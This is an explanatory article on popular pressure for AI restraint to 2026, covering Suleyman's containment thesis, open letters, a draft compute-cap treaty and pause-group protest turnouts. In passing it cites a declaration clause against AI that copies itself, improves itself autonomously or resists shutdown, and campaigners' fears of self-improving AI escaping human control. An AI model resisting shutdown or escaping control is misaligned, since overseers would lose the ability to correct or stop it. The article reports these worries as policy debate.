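# Public movements as a lever for AI restraint and their record to 2026

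## The 2023 claim that containing AI needs popular pressure

Popular pressure is organized action by people outside government and the AI companies to change what either of them does. On AI, it has included open letters, street protests, election spending, campaigns for legislation and fights over data center permits. Much of it aims at restraint, which means slowing, limiting or stopping the development of more capable AI, whether voluntarily or by law. Campaigners are usually concerned about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and about superintelligence, AI that would far outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

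A prominent argument that AI cannot be kept under control without popular pressure came from inside the industry, in *The Coming Wave*, which the British entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman published in September 2023 with Michael Bhaskar. In *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from the same month, the host recounts that Suleyman dropped out of Oxford, helped to start a telephone helpline for young Muslims and worked on human rights policy for the mayor of London before co-founding the AI company DeepMind in 2010. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Suleyman left Google in 2022 to co-found Inflection AI, maker of the chatbot Pi, and was running the company when the book appeared. He has been chief executive of Microsoft AI since 2024.

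### Containment and the ten steps

Suleyman calls the goal containment, which he defines as being able to "control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies", whether they are still in the laboratory or already in use. In some cases that means preventing a technology from spreading at all. Both points come from a passage of his book that Rowe (2025) reproduced for its publisher in *FROM THE PAGE*. In *Containment for AI*, Suleyman (2024) compared the effort to the American policy of containing the Soviet Union, but said the aim was to keep the technology safe and controlled rather than stop it, and to leave humanity "capable, at the limit, of saying no".

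Containment in Suleyman's sense is therefore broader than restraint, and a movement could win a good deal of it without winning any restraint. A government that licensed AI developers and audited their models, for example, would be containing AI even if companies kept training larger models as fast as before.

Suleyman does not find history encouraging. P2P Foundation's *Technological Containment*, a wiki summary of the book, lists attempts to hold back the printing press, the crossbow and the flying shuttle, along with the resistance of Tokugawa Japan and Qing China to foreign technology, all of which failed in the long run. His preferred example of success is aviation. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, another interview from September 2023, he attributed the safety of modern aircraft to "an extremely strict licensing regime".

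The book's last chapter offers ten steps, which start with the few people who build the technology and extend to society at large. They are technical safety research; audits; choke points that can buy time, such as the supply of advanced chips; critics who become builders; companies that answer to more than profit; governments that can build technology as well as regulate it; international treaties; a culture of admitting failures; popular movements; and coherence among all of these.

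### The movements step

In the ninth step, Suleyman objects to an argument that he and other technologists often make, that because "we" build technology, "we" can fix the problems it creates. Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs quote his objection in Issues in Science and Technology's *AI's Wave*: "there is no functional 'we' here". He means that no group exists that could decide such things on everyone's behalf, and he proposes "let's build one".

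The book's one-line summary of the step calls for "public input at every level", including pressure to hold each of the other components accountable. The public would therefore press the laboratories that do the safety research, the companies that decide what to train, the governments that write the rules and the diplomats who negotiate treaties. The step rests on a view of history in which norms change because people deliberately work to change them, and neither technologists nor governments can manage a powerful technology alone.

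In his 2024 essay, Suleyman said more about what the public should do. Containment will take laws and treaties, he wrote, but also "a massive global movement", in which consumers and citizens "agitate for and expect responsible technology". His historical parallel is the demand for green energy and environmentally friendly products, which he credits with pushing companies and governments into action. The parallel is loose. A household can reward a firm by buying its greener product. A person worried about frontier AI can switch chatbots, but no purchase determines whether a company trains a more capable model next year. Public pressure to contain AI would therefore have to work mostly through governments.

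Suleyman's 2023 interviews are more specific about what people should demand. He told 80,000 Hours that the law should require companies to disclose the size of their latest models, set a framework for dangerous capabilities such as coaching people to make biological weapons, and keep AI out of electioneering. He told Axios that powerful systems should require government licenses, and that he would "rather we act too early and slow down some innovation" than delay regulation. The summary of a podcast from the same month, Center for Humane Technology's *Mustafa Suleyman Says We Need to Contain AI* (2023), mentions collectively refusing certain forms of progress. Of these demands, only licensing and refusal could directly hold back frontier development.

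His own career is part of the reason for looking outside the companies. He told 80,000 Hours that he had spent a huge amount of his ten years at DeepMind trying to build external oversight into how it was run, and that "power doesn't want that". He said "I'm really stuck" when the interviewer asked for a realistic next step toward giving the wider public a say.

### Suleyman's statements since the book

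In the same conversation, Suleyman defended his company Inflection's plan to train models far larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest. He argued that the commercial and geopolitical incentives were so strong that his staying out would not make such models any less likely. If he is right, restraint by one company achieves little, and only a constraint that binds all of them at once would work. His argument therefore supports outside pressure more than it supports trusting Inflection. He also said that Inflection was not trying to build a superintelligence, and that earlier preoccupation with the subject had distracted from more practical debates.

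Two years later, Suleyman was leading a team with superintelligence in its name. He announced it in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), an essay published on November 6, a few weeks after an open letter had called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The team would build very advanced AI that stays subordinate to people, with limited autonomy and a tendency toward particular fields such as medicine. Suleyman opens the essay by asking what kind of AI the world really wants. He calls containment necessary and a task for all of humanity, and he welcomes discussion of the "societal boundaries, norms and laws" that should surround the work.

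The public has a smaller role in this essay than in the book. Suleyman names commercial labs, start-ups and governments as those who must take part in containment. He mentions the public later, alongside regulators, as a party to conversations. He also answers his opening question by saying that humanist superintelligence is the kind he believes the world wants, but he cites no poll, vote or consultation to support this.

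Within weeks, he was again encouraging people to make demands collectively. *British-Syrian AI boss Mustafa Suleyman calls for a 'humanist' AI*, by Shehadi, reports that on BBC radio on December 29, 2025, he urged people to be more aware of the risks and to call together for an ethical approach. "Fear is healthy and necessary," he said. He singled out systems that improve themselves, set their own goals and act with complete autonomy, which he said people probably could not control.

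In September 2026, after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had set off an argument about the pace of AI, Suleyman issued a code of conduct for Microsoft's model development. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, quotes him as saying that "now's the time for coordination", meaning that labs should disclose to responsible third parties how capable their models are. He would not say whether Microsoft was joining a safety pact among the labs. He also called for an "urgent public debate", according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic*. On November 30 he told Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it", and that in such a case developers should stop entirely, according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). That is a stronger commitment to stopping than anything in his 2023 interviews, but neither it nor the code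 of conduct gives anyone outside Microsoft the power to enforce a limit.

### What the critics doubted

Reviewers of *The Coming Wave* tended to find its warnings more convincing than its remedies. A review on the website Prometheus Root makes the most direct criticism of the ninth step, calling mass social movements, international cooperation and corporate accountability correct aspirations that remain "underspecified as mechanisms". Mitcham and Fuchs make a related point about the missing "we". Suleyman uses the word at various times for himself and his coauthor, AI researchers, scientists and engineers generally, the West and all humanity, so it is hard to tell who is supposed to organize whom. They call many of his proposals deeply naive, though they argue this in detail only for his "Apollo program" for safety research. They also grant that lawmakers in Europe and the United States had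 begun to act on the steps about government and treaties.

Captain Brad Worley's review of *The Coming Wave*, written for the US Air Force's Air University, dismisses most or all of the book's ten steps as "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of the bureaucracy and cost they would involve. That objection applies more to audits and treaties than to a popular movement, which can begin without bureaucracy or expense.

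Joshua Huminski raised a more political worry in Diplomatic Courier's *Keeping AIs in Their Box*, from October 2023. He called the steps generally sensible but described a public that enjoyed ChatGPT without thinking about what lay behind it, a Congress that could barely pass a budget, and great-power competition that made a global agreement very unlikely. He added that even when a well-informed majority agrees that something should be done, action may not follow. Polls can show whether the public is as indifferent as he supposed, and the legislative record can show whether agreement leads to action.

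In *Containing AI In Open Societies*, Gardels argued that the obstacle arises even earlier, because digital media pass information from one private space to another without creating a public sphere in which a society can deliberate. He concluded that renewing democratic institutions has to come before everything else. On that view, a movement for containment might never properly form, whatever people think about AI.

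### Three readings of the claim

The claim that containing AI needs popular pressure can mean that pressure is necessary, helpful, or sufficient, and each meaning requires different evidence to support or refute it.

Suleyman's wording supports the strict reading, that there will be no containment without a movement. One clear case of lasting restraint on frontier AI that officials or companies adopted without public pressure would refute that reading as applied to restraint. Some of his own examples suggest that such restraint is possible. He credits aviation safety to licensing and doesn't mention a mass movement. He told 80,000 Hours that American export controls on advanced chips probably slowed Chinese AI training by 30 to 50 percent, and he described the controls as a declaration of economic war, not as a concession to campaigners. But these controls restrain a rival, and the harder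 case is a government that restrains its own companies. There, the strict reading could gain support only gradually, if quiet reform kept failing and limits arrived only where people had pushed for them.

The claim that pressure helps, by making restraint more likely, earlier or stronger, is more modest and easier to test. The best evidence would be a legislature or company that changed course after a campaign, with votes, dates or internal records connecting the two, while a comparable one that faced no campaign did not change. Evidence against the claim would be finding the same decisions with or without a campaign, or campaigns provoking a backlash that left the rules weaker.

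Suleyman does not claim that popular pressure is sufficient to contain AI. He wrote in 2024 that regulation, technical safety and new forms of governance were "necessary—but not sufficient", and he included the tenth step, coherence, because no single measure works alone. If public pressure led to restraint despite opposition from both industry and government, that would be evidence that pressure is sufficient. A large and lasting majority that demands limits without getting them is evidence against this, though pressure could still be necessary or useful.

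### The route from concern to restraint

Testing any of these readings requires tracing the pressure from its source to its effect. Concern has to lead to organization, then to pressure on someone who can decide, then to a binding rule or a company commitment, and finally to actual restraint, and any of these steps can fail.

Polls measure concern, but they mostly record which side people favor rather than salience, which is how much an issue weighs with people when they vote or act. A politician may safely ignore a view that almost everyone holds if very few people vote on it. Organizing turns concern into something others have to answer, such as a letter with signatures, a protest group, or a super PAC, which is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The organizers then have to reach a person or body with the authority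 to decide, such as a legislator, a company board or a county commission.

Decisions differ greatly in force. Binding law means a rule that has taken effect and that a court or agency can enforce, which excludes pledges, resolutions and unpassed bills. In July 2023 Inflection and six other companies signed voluntary commitments with the White House on matters such as security testing, and Suleyman said soon afterward that some of the commitments should become law. A pause is a temporary halt to training more capable frontier models. Under a conditional pause, a company promises to halt only if every other major developer credibly does the same. Even a law may not last, because in the United States federal law can override state laws, which is known as preemption.

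Not every binding rule restrains AI development, either. The duty to disclose a model's size, the first item on Suleyman's 2023 list, would bind companies without slowing them down. A data center moratorium, in which a town, county or state temporarily stops issuing permits for new data centers, does halt construction in one place, though the developer may build elsewhere.

The campaign over Google's AI ethics board moved the company quickly but did not restrain its AI work. In the account Suleyman gave 80,000 Hours, he and his colleagues spent two years setting up a board of nine independent members. It could not block a technology and depended on what the company chose to show it, but he saw it as a first step toward outside scrutiny. One member was the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and people objected on Twitter and elsewhere to her past remarks about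 gay and transgender people. Within days, campaigners at universities were pressing other members to resign. Three did, she then left too, and the board ended within a week. The campaign combined concern, organization and pressure, but it produced no rule or commitment. Google lost interest in the idea, and its parent company, Alphabet, backed away from a plan to give DeepMind a separate legal structure with a duty to consider everyone its decisions affected. The campaigners had wanted to change who sat on the board, not to slow AI down, and Suleyman is not a neutral source, since they ended his project.

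## What open letters have asked for and what followed

The organizers of an open letter write a short text, recruit signers whose judgment people trust, and give the names to the press. The letter can't compel anyone, but they hope the coverage will show people who worry in private that respected scientists share the worry. A politician can then raise the subject by quoting a Nobel laureate, with less risk of looking eccentric. In its introduction to the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety wrote that people found the most severe risks hard to voice, and that it wanted to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. An opinion is common knowledge when people share it and each of them knows that the others do.

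Signing an open letter takes almost no effort, so a large number of signatures is better evidence of how widely a text spread than of what its signers would do to support it. Organizers also vary in how carefully they check names. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, confirmed the signers of its 2023 statement by email or personal contact. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against large-scale technological risks, confirms email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review the names, but it contacts only some signers directly. Between them, the two organizations were behind all five main texts on restraint published from March 2023 to November 2026.

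### The two letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute published the first of these letters, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a pause if the companies refused. They wanted the pause to be verifiable but did not explain how anyone would check it. They wrote that decisions about developing such systems "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signers on March 29, among them Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter's page showed 33,705 signatures on February 23, 2026.

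Silicon Valley did not heed the call for a six-month pause, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025), which covered the institute's later petition. Musk announced his AI company, xAI, in July 2023. In September, when the pause would have ended, Suleyman was defending Inflection's plan to train models far larger than GPT-4.

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists four leaders of Anthropic who signed, including its chief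 executive, Dario Amodei. Hundreds of people signed, far fewer than signed the pause letter, but they included leaders of the companies that a pause would have stopped. These leaders could sign because, unlike the pause letter, the statement did not commit them to anything or specify who should act or what they should do.

Politicians did start to talk about extinction. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public arena handles risk, notes that the question reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the president's lectern in the European Parliament before the British government held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The letters were probably not the only cause. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, suggests that ChatGPT drew interest and investment into AI, which led to more concern about the risks. If so, some of the same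 conversations would have happened without any letter. Still, the effect best supported by the record is the one the center had aimed for, making the subject easier to raise.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's next major attempt was the Statement on Superintelligence, which was short enough for very different people to sign. Its signers called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until there was also "strong public buy-in". The institute released the statement on October 22, 2025, the date of Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), although some of the institute's own pages now carry other dates.

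The two conditions are independent, so the prohibition would stand if scientists agreed that a superintelligence would be safe but most people still did not want one. The requirement of public consent distinguishes the statement from the 2023 pause letter, whose signers wanted more powerful systems to wait until there was confidence that their effects would be positive and their risks manageable. It also brings the statement close to Suleyman's view that no existing "we" can make such decisions for everyone. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained in the press release that nobody developing these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK". The institute published a poll of Americans on the same day as evidence of what humanity would answer.

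The release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026; the institute has since redated this copy), highlighted signers who disagree about most other things. Those from the American right included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed, as did Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama. Others included a papal adviser on AI, former Irish president Mary Robinson, Prince Harry, the actor Stephen Fry and the musician will.i.am. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed again.

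The signers had different reasons. Moore called superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and unnecessary. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to AI that grooms children and sells advertising, and Fry to a power that people could neither understand nor control. The institute listed concerns ranging from lost jobs and civil liberties to national security and extinction. A coalition this broad shows politicians that the demand is not confined to one party. It is weaker evidence that the signers would agree on a law, since a rule protecting children from chatbots might satisfy one signer without addressing another's concerns.

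The signers did not all describe the demand in the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the best-known signers, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. That description fits the condition about scientific consensus but fits the condition about public agreement poorly, because even a developer with a perfectly safe system would still need that agreement.

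The 2025 call to ban the development of superintelligence gained signers quickly. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) appeared on the day of release, and The Daily Beast soon counted more than 2,000 names. By that evening the Future of Life Institute was announcing more than 15,000. At the end of the month, the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reported almost 65,000 signers, including eight Nobel laureates, seven former members of Congress from both parties, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

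In June 2026 the institute's list of open letters showed 134,015 signatures for the *Statement on Superintelligence*. A July 2026 copy of the statement's own website showed 71,390, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō collected with the same petition. Neither page gives a reason for the difference, and one may have been out of date. Even the lower figure is about twice the total for the 2023 pause letter.

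The companies did not respond by stopping. Suleyman's announcement of Microsoft's superintelligence team came fifteen days after the release.

### What a prohibition would have to define

According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had advised the Trump White House on AI, objected that the statement lacked details on how to carry out a moratorium and that doing so would be difficult. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus is useful because it motivates people to work out the details. Both points can be true, but a legislature could not enact the statement as written.

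A law banning superintelligence would first need to define it, and the institute has used two definitions. The press release described AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks", while the statement's website refers to AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" of them. A system could meet the first definition years before the second. Because a ban on the finished system would come too late, the law would also have to prohibit an earlier step, using a measurable stand-in such as the amount of computation used in training. Someone would have to certify that scientists agreed and that the public had consented, whether through polls, a referendum or a legislative vote. Developers could carry on in other countries unless those countries adopted the same rule.

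*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out to describe what the prohibition could look like in practice. The institute is a nonprofit whose researchers argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries join, and those that refused could face sanctions. Scher and colleagues reject a halt by one country because they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause.

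The treaty's central limit is on training computation, which Scher and colleagues count in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The treaty would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. By their figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. People could keep using such models but could not train new ones at that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous.

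Inspectors would need to know where the chips are to enforce the limits. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips from a small number of suppliers, and the coalition would trace them through sales records, power consumption, intelligence services and whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to those facilities until engineers developed tamper-resistant controls on the chips.

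A cap on computation is not enough, because better algorithms produce more capable models from the same number of operations. The treaty would therefore also ban some research, mainly work that advances toward superintelligence or helps people evade verification. This ban is the most intrusive part of the design and probably the hardest to enforce, since a research idea leaves no purchase records or electricity bills.

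Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, putting sensitive information at risk and creating some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for it does not exist. Their draft sets out what a prohibition would involve, which critics had complained nobody could do, but its details go far beyond what the signers endorsed. The statement does not commit signers such as Bannon and Rice to a council run by Washington and Beijing, or to limits on what scientists may study.

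### From superintelligence to a single company

The next major text, the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, was longer and covered much more. The Future of Life Institute released it on March 4, 2026, with faith groups, conservative media voices, labor unions and progressive organizations, according to *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). Its principles fall under five headings: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentration of power, protecting the human experience, human agency and liberty, and the responsibility of AI companies. Signers agree only with "the spirit" of these principles.

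*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, as copied on the website Sharing4Good, opposes a superintelligence race in one of its many clauses. Another clause would rule out AI that can copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. A third would require independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system whose controllability is in doubt, and would let the reviewers prohibit it. These clauses would restrain development directly, while much of the rest concerns how companies treat their users.

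Organizations mattered more than individual names this time. Particle.news' *Broad Coalition Unveils 'Pro-Human AI' Declaration Calling for Human Control* reported more than 40 endorsing organizations on the day of release, while the institute's list of letters shows no total for individual signatures. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*'s website lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders among the endorsers. Unlike a list of celebrities, unions and churches have members, staff and local branches, so their support could matter more in a legislature than another thousand names. Most of what followed was more organizing. The declaration's website directs visitors to the mailing list of Protect What's Human, a multimillion-dollar campaign for state and federal AI rules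 that the institute had started in February.

The fifth text, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, was published on November 18, 2026, and targets a single developer. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. The signers conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its "reckless attempt to amass power". The Center for AI Safety, which had collected Amodei's signature on the extinction statement in 2023, said in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it was joining a coalition. Six days later, the center wrote in its newsletter that it had led the effort.

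*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the center's charges that Anthropic was presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, had in February dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The signers included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, the leaders of several pause groups, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Because hostility to Anthropic's position united people who want opposite things from AI policy, their signatures are limited evidence of support for restraint.

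The statement also does not ask for any particular rule. Aguirre proposed one in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), saying that Anthropic should stop pursuing self-improving AI and press for binding legislation that would make its competitors stop too.

The organizers seem to have had investors in mind, since Anthropic's shares were to start trading the next day. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reported about 430 signatures by the evening of November 19, and by November 24 there were more than 1,000. A one-day campaign was unlikely to stop the offering, and it went ahead. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the offering raised more than $81 billion, the most of any in history.

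### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics believe letters about extinction do damage even when they succeed. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. These critics worry that attention is limited, so people who hear about human extinction will care less about biased software, misinformation or lost jobs. If they were right, the letters would reduce support for rules that are easier to pass.

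*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. In each, some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

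Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The effects below are the differences, in rating-scale points, between people who read the extinction headlines and the control group. The P-values are adjusted for the large number of comparisons, and a value below 0.05 is conventionally considered significant.

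| Rating | Experiment and scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
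| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The extinction headlines raised concern about extinction by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about other harms, and in the first experiment they raised it. The best evidence that they distract people from other harms is a 0.42-point fall in concern in the second experiment, which just missed significance after adjustment. The fall did not recur in the larger third experiment, although that one had no British participants. Participants in the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read.

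These results are evidence against the idea that ordinary people have a fixed amount of worry. They do not show the effect on officials, whose time is limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, notes that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction changes institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Reading a few headlines may also affect people differently from years of campaigning. The organizers have moved toward combining the two concerns, most clearly in the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

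### What the letters changed

The letters have most clearly affected press coverage. The superintelligence statement alone drew reports from the Associated Press, Fox, CNBC, CBS, *The Guardian* and the *Washington Post*. The letters also supplied phrases such as "risk of extinction" and "prohibition on superintelligence" for people with more power than the signers to use. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, has the demand of the 2025 statement in its title. The statement's influence on the bill's language is traceable, but this does not prove that the bill depended on the statement. California's new AI transparency law was not a result of the statement, although the institute's newsletter celebrated the law in the same issue as the statement. The governor had signed it about three weeks before the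 statement came out.

The idea of slowing down has also spread within the companies. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, who had also signed the extinction statement. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". These tools would make a slowdown possible, but the signatories did not call for one. They said they were acting because companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, so events in the laboratories may have persuaded them more than anything the public had signed.

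No frontier developer is known to have canceled or delayed a training run because of an open letter, though development might have gone even faster without the letters. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 call for a pause, cites a report by the evaluator METR as evidence that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research has nearly doubled the speed of development. Voluntary promises have not held up well either. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute's Tegmark said that some companies had once broadly prohibited military work, but "boy oh boy has that changed," with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now among those seeking to work with the military.

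## Pause groups, their protests and the companies' answers

Joining a protest takes more commitment than signing an open letter, because people have to give up part of a day and show strangers what they think. The size of a crowd is therefore better evidence of how much people care about an issue than a list of signatures is. Several groups have organized protests about AI since 2023. Their members agree that a few companies should not decide how fast the technology advances, but they disagree about what should happen instead.

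### What the groups want

PauseAI wants governments to halt frontier AI development by treaty. Campaigners founded it in the Netherlands in 2023 (Allan, 2026, *Marching Against AI Data Centres*), and it reported being active in more than 14 countries by February 2026 (PauseAI, 2026). Under its proposal, an international agency would decide when developers could safely build more powerful systems. A large enough group of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman system, which would give bargaining power to countries that fear missing out on the benefits. PauseAI leaves treaty drafting to others, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers wrote a draft treaty that would cap the computation used in training.

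The national groups lobby as well as march. PauseAI US, which is independent of the rest, had about 30 local groups in 2026 and hoped to reach 75 by the end of the year. It trained volunteers in Washington and arranged for at least 60 of them to meet with congressional offices. PauseAI UK spent about £100,000 a year, all of it from the international organization, which could promise money only until the end of June 2026. The UK group's own appeal had raised about £5,000 by then. The Future of Life Institute's campaign for AI rules, by comparison, has a budget in the millions of dollars.

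Stop the AI Race directs its demand at company heads instead of governments. It wants each to promise publicly to pause frontier development "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same" (Sloan, 2026). In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the novelist Robin Sloan wrote that he would not have joined a march against AI in general, but was impressed by a protest movement with an actual objective that companies could conceivably meet.

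Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. Its members practice civil disobedience, and police have arrested some of them for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.

The British group Pull The Plug is more concerned with AI products already in use. Its organizers write in *About Us* that they are not "anti-AI" and want the government to fund citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would hear from experts and then make binding decisions. Of all the groups' demands, this one comes closest to building the "we" that Suleyman thought was missing. The assemblies would not necessarily produce restraint, since they could vote to speed up some uses of AI.

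QuitGPT, which organizes a boycott, was reporting millions of public commitments to use AI tools less or not at all by March 2026, according to Dada's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026).

The newest group, Irreplaceable, has the broadest support among established organizations. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions launched it in August 2026 to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and win federal legislation, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). Its demand, "freeze AI now", borrows from the 1980s campaign for a nuclear freeze. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement, Food & Water Watch, Public Citizen and the Women's March, as well as Stop the AI Race. The organizers mention careers, backyards and privacy alongside the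 danger to people's lives.

Such alliances bring together people with different priorities. PauseAI and Pull The Plug marched together in London in February 2026 in roughly equal numbers, although people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms have often regarded each other as a distraction. That autumn the two groups marched separately in the city, two weeks apart. Pull The Plug held the second march with Extinction Rebellion, a climate group known for civil disobedience.

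### How many people have turned out

The first protest by PauseAI UK, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, had two participants. One was Joseph Miller, now the group's director, who described it to the local press (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). On October 21 that year, PauseAI and its allies planned protests in seven cities in six countries, which they billed as the largest AI safety protest up to then. PauseAI UK grew slowly at first, and by spring 2025 it had never drawn 50 people to a protest.

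The march of February 28, 2026 was much larger. Protesters walked from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross to the offices of Google and Meta. The organizers counted more than 300 people and called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI, while other accounts put the crowd between a couple of hundred and 500. In San Francisco, Stop the AI Race drew nearly 200 people in March and a somewhat larger crowd on July 11, which *Photos* (Hunter, 2026) put at "hundreds". Only about two dozen came to its September 17 rally outside a technology conference (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

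The counts differ most for PauseAI's march in London on November 21. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, gives around 1,000 and, in the same sentence, repeats the organizers' description of the march as their largest rally. Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, based on interviews with the marchers, gives "hundreds", and Allan gives 300. None explains how anyone counted. Allan also appears to be mistaken in crediting PauseAI with a larger march in Edinburgh a week earlier. Stanners (2026), in *Thousands march to stop AI data centres*, published by Friends of the Earth Scotland, describes that march as a protest against data centers, backed by more than 80 organizations.

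| Date | Protest | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | PauseAI UK, London | 2 (Foot, from an organizer) |
| February 28, 2026 | PauseAI, Pull The Plug and others, London | More than 300 (PauseAI); a couple of hundred to 500 in other accounts |
| March 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | Nearly 200 (Dada) |
| July 11, 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | "Hundreds" (Hunter); "low hundreds" (Sloan, a participant) |
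| September 17, 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | About two dozen (Torrez) |
| October 20, 2026 | Irreplaceable's walkout, 50 US cities and campuses | About two dozen at OpenAI's San Francisco office (KQED) |
| November 14, 2026 | March against data centers, Edinburgh | Over 6,000 (Stanners, for the campaign); about 6,000 (Allan) |
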